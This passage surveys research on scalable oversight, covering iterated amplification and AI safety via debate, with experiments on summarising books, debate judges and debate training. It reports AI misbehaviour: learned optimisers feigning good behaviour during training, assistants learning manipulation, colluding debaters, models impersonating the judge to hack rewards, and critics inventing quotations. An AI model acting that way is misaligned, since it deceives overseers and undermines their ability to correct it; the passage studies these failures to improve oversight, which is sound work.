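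One problem went through 41 players without anyone fixing an error in a single line of code. One player recalled spending all ten minutes of a turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans drew no firm conclusion, since practised teams might do much better. The players also worked in sequence rather than in a tree, so nobody could hand out several sub-questions and combine the answers.

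Ought (2020) then tested whether people could check an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw only one step, and at least four of them rated each step. The method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

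Ought collected 2,722 judgments and chose the pass marks afterwards, to accept as many true claims as possible while letting through few false ones.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step at a time, with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

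The extra level of sub-claims made little difference, and the results were fragile. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Requiring every step to pass also rejects many true claims. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time.

Some errors came from splitting up the task. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were adults, but the clues were too spread out to fit in a short quotation. Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to help, but had not yet tested either. A reader later commented on Evans's announcement of the results, asking what had become of the experiments and what that implied for alignment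 schemes of this kind. By then, Ought had moved towards automating reasoning with language models.

### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky was most interested in the scheme's use of imitation. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but not whether it also uses the computer's memory chips to transmit a phone signal. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid it, because the copy would have the person's properties and no others.

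But imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose moves an expert on that player could not distinguish from the player's own. Yudkowsky concluded that any AI able to copy people exactly would already be a superintelligence, and that its makers would have to align it before they could use it to align anything else.

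When copies are inexact, the kind of error matters. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano known to be five IQ points less intelligent but otherwise identical, but not one that merely seemed human in conversation, because it could have any flaw that people fail to notice. Since the scheme also copies groups of copies, he wanted a reason to think that goodness survives repeated imperfect copying.

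Christiano agreed that exact imitation was not plausible and said he did not depend on it. He expected the copies to be less capable and to make many mistakes, but wanted to ensure that these did not include pursuing something harmful. Part of his answer was informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer learns enough about how an agent chose an action to recognise harmful side effects. The amplified group would be the overseer, and the agent might share part of its network with a model that explains its reasoning. Developers would also need ways to find the rare situations in which an agent behaves very badly. Christiano wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either part proved impossible.

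They had earlier discussed training a million different predictors and removing the dishonest ones by comparing their predictions with real people. In Yudkowsky's estimate, a dishonest predictor with a chance to insert its own text in a billion out of a quadrillion messages would have to take one millionth of its probability away from honest predictions. Each comparison with a real person would therefore lower its odds by about one part in a million. A million comparisons would lower them by a factor of 2.7, and seven million by a factor of about 1,000. Allowing for the luckiest of a million predictors raises the total to 14 million comparisons. Each requires a person to think for a day, so together they would take about 38,000 years of thought.

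Yudkowsky was unsure of this calculation, and Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a few comparisons per bad predictor. But Christiano had become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors, and preferred to verify or inspect a single model. He agreed that nobody would use a scheme that made AI a million times slower, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly rule it out.

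### A learner with aims of its own

These arguments rest on the assumption that the trained model might have a goal other than predicting H. Yudkowsky expected such a goal to result from any training process powerful enough to produce general intelligence, and he drew the same analogy with evolution that he later used in his book with Soares.

Christiano thought the analogy proved that the problem exists but not how hard it is, because developers can construct situations that would reveal a wrong goal and can supervise training with an AI nearly as intelligent as the new one. He also thought they could aim for something easier than a precise goal, which he compared to breeding an animal for docility. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

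In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues restated the worry in "Risks from Learned Optimization", in terms that did not depend on amplification. Training searches for a network that scores well on some objective. The network it finds may itself search for actions that score well on an objective of its own, and the paper called such a network a mesa-optimiser. It is inner misaligned if its objective differs from the training objective. Such a network, if it understood its situation, might behave well throughout training so that nobody would change it. In amplification, the next round would use copies of that network as helpers.

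The people in the group could cause a similar problem without any fault in training. One critic on LessWrong imagined that H asks several assistants for a plan and stops as soon as one plan looks good. Distillation then favours assistants that please H quickly, and after a few more rounds they may become expert at manipulation. H might also distrust whoever will be in charge in later rounds and use the assistants to influence them.

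The same critic doubted that "preserving alignment" meant anything definite. A spam filter is harmless while it can only sort messages, but might not be if it could also decide who sends them. Each round gives the assistant new tasks and powers, so good behaviour in one round is limited evidence of good behaviour in the next. A helper also cannot judge a small task without knowing the wider situation. A helper driving someone to a meeting needs to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way, and whether the pigeon is the last of its species. Telling every helper everything would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work. Corrigibility is a partial answer, since a helper that does not know can ask, but the person it asks may not know either.

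The critic admitted that the examples of manipulation could easily be patched, but worried that nobody would know when the last one had been found. Yudkowsky thought the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its makers already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because very few ideas directly addressed any part of the problem.

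### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a partial version of iterated amplification on a real task. They trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words, though the model could read only about 1,500 at a time. A program cut each book into sections, the model summarised them, and then it summarised the summaries until one remained. People taught the model by writing summaries and comparing pairs of them. They had to read only the short text being summarised, and Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much.

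For the test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. Human summaries were much better on average.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than the individual steps, because errors accumulated as the model summarized its earlier summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only part of the chapter and reported a proposal of marriage. Judges rated each step only against the text the model had received, so a judge who compared a later summary with the earlier ones would have had no reason to object. Someone who suspected the mistake could have traced it through the tree to the original passage, which is an advantage over a model that summarizes a book in a single step.

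A slow build-up of love or resentment is harder to recover, since each sign of it may be too small to mention in any chapter's summary. Training on the upper levels also did not help. A model trained only on the first part of each tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

This is the best early evidence that people can supervise a task they have no time to do themselves, but it leaves out much of Christiano's scheme. The program always cut up the text the same way, so nobody had to decide how to split a question, and the researchers never distilled the whole process into one model. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of how language models divide up problems, notes that fixed divisions are efficient and predictable but cannot adapt to each input.

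### Language models that delegate

Language models can now choose the divisions themselves. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports one check in which a model with 72 billion parameters split 120 questions into steps, and human reviewers judged 103 of the splits (86%) valid. That rate is good for a single split, but if an answer depended on a tree of five such splits with independent errors, all five would be valid only 47% of the time. As the paper's title indicates, splitting a question does not supply facts that a model lacks.

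The evidence is better that weak helpers can do the parts of a task once someone has divided it well. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, from one small enough to run on an ordinary computer to one of the most capable available. All nine scored identically on the tasks the researchers had split up, but the stronger models still did better on the one task that could not be split. Much of the gain came from using ordinary software for the parts that follow fixed rules, which helps less with a question such as which transit system a city should build. *SCOPE* (2026) turned written policies into series of simple questions and also found that accuracy then depended much less on the model answering them, though weaker models needed more questions.

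Developers have also trained models to delegate to copies of themselves, mainly to improve performance. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) found that models often recovered from a bad first division of the task, but that this division still affected the final result. A small model improved after training on the recorded work of a much larger one, which taught it the recursive steps, whereas Christiano's distilled model would learn only the answers. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning trained one model to fill every position in the tree. Most of the sub-tasks were smaller versions of the main task, as in the toy problems of 2018, so it is unclear how well the skill would transfer to questions whose parts have little in common.

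*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) comes closer to full iterated amplification. Its model first learned from 15,000 explained positions but still recommended poor and even illegal moves. The researchers then used search to find better explanations, trained the model to produce them without searching, and repeated the process. Chess provides an outside standard, which Yudkowsky thought amplification would lack. He had argued that a Go program with no measure of winning could not improve indefinitely by imitating longer runs of itself. Christiano answered that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as they like, but that this would be good enough.

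When no such standard exists, the system has to judge its own parts. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model that delegates a sub-task first writes weighted criteria for success, so that it cannot adjust them to fit what its helper does. The same network writes the criteria and does the work, and the researchers warn that rewarding both for the final result could teach it to score its own work higher without improving it. They therefore train the criteria with a different signal.

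*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps the judge separate from the model being trained. A weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and the strong model learns to produce unaided the answers it would give if it saw the criticism. The critic does not have to know the right answer, but its comments must be useful and not misleading. That becomes harder to guarantee as the strong model learns things the critic cannot understand.

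## Debate between AI systems

Someone who cannot judge an AI system's answer may also be unable to judge another system's criticism of it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting the two systems reply to each other until the argument reaches a point that a person can judge. The researchers had the idea while trying to understand iterated amplification better.

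Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train a single model by having it play both sides many times, much as DeepMind trained its Go programs. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

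The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that lies loses to a competent opponent, and the best strategy is to tell the truth. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or prices, but if Alice is a skilled debater who chose her strongest objection, and it failed, her other objections would probably have failed too.

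### Narrowing a question to one fact

Irving and colleagues also described a small-scale debate that works the same way, about how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. There are 18, but Alice says there are 19. The judge has time to test only one number. Bob asks Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range, then picks a half in which she has counted too many.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Part Bob disputes |
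|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 49 |

Alice now has to claim that 49 is prime. The judge sees that it is 7 × 7, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong at every step. If she had given the correct total, 18, Bob would have had nothing to attack. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40 splits.

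Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to describe how far this could go. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that doubling the size of the question multiplies the running time by no more than some fixed factor. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI system supplies an answer x to question q and H checks it, the arrangement can settle questions of the form

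Is there an x such that H(q, x) = 1?

These make up the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. A completed sudoku is an example. If Bob can reply to x with a statement y, the question becomes

Is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1?

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. These problems include working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A novice who cannot tell which opening move is best can still count the score after two perfect players finish the game.

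The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge is slow but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the proof an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They also knew of no theory guaranteeing that training would find the best strategies. For example, the debaters might both become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) addresses the lack of a guarantee, and argues that research on scalable oversight should start from what systems can learn.

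### Digits, pets and people

The 2018 paper included one experiment, with handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels that contained ink. Two debaters then saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, any wrong guess counts for the liar | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
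|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column reports a demanding test, because the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image. Committing the liar to one digit made a large difference, since it could no longer change its answer to suit the pixels already shown. The judge still often mistook a 4 for a 9, probably because the rules allowed debaters to show only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to the gap at the top of the 4.

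The debaters in the experiment could not falsify pixels and did not use language. The experiment therefore shows that opponents can pick good evidence for a weak judge, but it does not test whether a judge can resist a misleading argument. People also debated informally whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each side could reveal one pixel, and the honest side usually won.

Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell wanted proper experiments of this kind. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes that people play both debaters and the judge. The experimenters should know the right answer, the wrong answer should be plausible, and the debaters should know more than the judge. Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists for the work.

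Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses, so that it would work above some threshold of ability and make errors worse below it. Majority votes behave like this. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

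### Persuasion, collusion and questions that do not break down

Irving and colleagues admitted that training a powerful AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They replied that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool whoever rewards it, and that debate at least adds an opponent who gains by exposing the deception. This helps only if the opponent can persuade the judge, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and the opponent may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

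"AI Safety via Debate" argued that one short sentence was unlikely to be enough to manipulate someone into doing something dangerous. If one debater needs several sentences, the other can win by pointing out the manipulation. But a single success might be enough to free a misaligned system from its developers' control.

Two copies of the same model might also agree to lie. Irving and colleagues relied on the scoring to prevent this, since neither debater gains by helping the other. They rejected rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then coordinate on lies that sound consistent. The protection would disappear if one debater hacked the software so that both always won.

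Some questions do not reduce to a single disputed fact, as when a doctor weighs twenty weak signs. One debater could summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts simply add up, but may not work when they interact. Debates about random processes are also difficult, because a debater could choose events that are each plausible but almost impossible together, like a hundred heads in a row. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who showed that a question could not be settled, but recognised that debate would be useless if this argument always won.

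### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of lay judges. They accepted only judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be careful but still need the debaters.

Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they meant by a word partway through a debate. Barnes and Christiano therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim and introduced cross-examination. In a debate between AI systems, developers would save a copy of each debater as it made a statement. The opponent could later question that copy, which would not know what had been said since. In the human trials, a teammate who had read only the debate up to that statement could take the copy's place.

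Under these rules, a dishonest debater could still build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim, F. They choose a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and one of them is false.

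Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has about a 5% chance of finding the error. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has about a one in a thousand chance of being false. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely sound. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct flawed arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying.

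The PSPACE result avoids the problem because a debater with unlimited computing power would know which step was false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither. They expected iterated amplification to face the same problem, since a person might split a question into parts that the model cannot answer.

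One reader suggested that both sides write out their whole arguments and then quote each other's contradictions. The reply was that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write out. Another reader proposed a separate debate about whether an argument looked suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may have no step-by-step reason to give the judge.

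A third reader argued that most real disputes are between worldviews in which each wrong belief makes the others harder to disprove, so opponents never agree on the individual steps. Someone answered that every argument, including that reader's, rests on unproven assumptions. This is true, but a judge who shares the liar's assumptions would still be hard to correct.

### Newer protocols

Irving later joined the UK AI Security Institute, which considers debate a promising way to amplify human judgment. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits a claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks the claim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the debate continues with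 that claim.

If one of 1,000 claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a probability of 99.9%. Alice cannot gain by hiding the error, because she doesn't know where it is. If Bob's estimates are treated as independent, they imply only a 37% chance that all 1,000 claims are true, so he can still doubt her conclusion.

But Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument if he couldn't tell that it was sound. The guarantee therefore covers only "stable" problems, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the answer. A long proof is not stable if one wrong step would ruin it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler protocol in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is stronger, but it covers the same class of problems.

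In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, less than three typed characters. The result applies to perfect debates and exact questions, and human judges would need more context to understand what they were reading.

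The judge might also reach the right verdict and still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can choose how to frame true evidence. For example, a patient may feel differently about an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and estimator roles on questions about long texts. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attributed these failures to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient descent can learn. But each model had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how more capable models would behave.

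### Does debate help the judge?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters quote from a text that the judge could not read. Debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when the debater was GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

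Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see all the relevant material, which suggests that debaters had helped partly by finding the right passage. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy was also a weak baseline in these studies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with it when the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

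Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model solved a problem and defended its solution, and in the debate condition a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored the judge from 0 to 100 on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions.

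| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after hearing the critic. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

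A commenter on *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge*, a forum post about the study, objected that the critic was not an adversary because it was allowed to agree, and that the method was closer to an elaborate way of grading. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking for a second opinion, but not for the claim that competition makes systems honest.

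The gap in ability between debaters and judge also affects how well debate works. In 2025 Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games, in which the overseer had to detect deception in a party game, find hidden flaws in code, or manage a simulated conflict. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, to measure the gap between the overseer and the system being overseen. At the same gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but in every game its success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

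The largest recent test with people found that debate helped human judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, whereas with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

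The debate group improved significantly, but it started lower. With about 100 people per experiment, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The judges chose between two answers, and even after a debate they were wrong more than 40% of the time. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

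### Training the debaters

These experiments mostly used debates between already trained models to help a judge. But the 2018 proposal was to train models by debate, and researchers began to test this on capable language models in 2026.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a substitute for training that takes less compute. They generated up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming questions and kept the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, choosing from more solutions convinced the judge more often but made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most successful critiques brought no significant further gain.

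Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a much weaker model as the judge. Its solutions became more accurate than with consultancy. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic gained from every rejection and had the last word. The solver still improved, apparently because a good solution remained its best chance of winning.

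Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a better result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics and used the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simpler baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The model soon learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

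With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, much as people compare clips or texts, led to reward hacking even faster than the baseline did.

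The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Even with the limit, telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, since its rewards still trained it to find fault. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

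In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This is a problem for the central claim of 2018, which depends on the truth being persuasive as well as known. Mathematics also has definite answers, so the critic had real errors to find. The team had not yet tested the method on tasks that call for value judgments, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.
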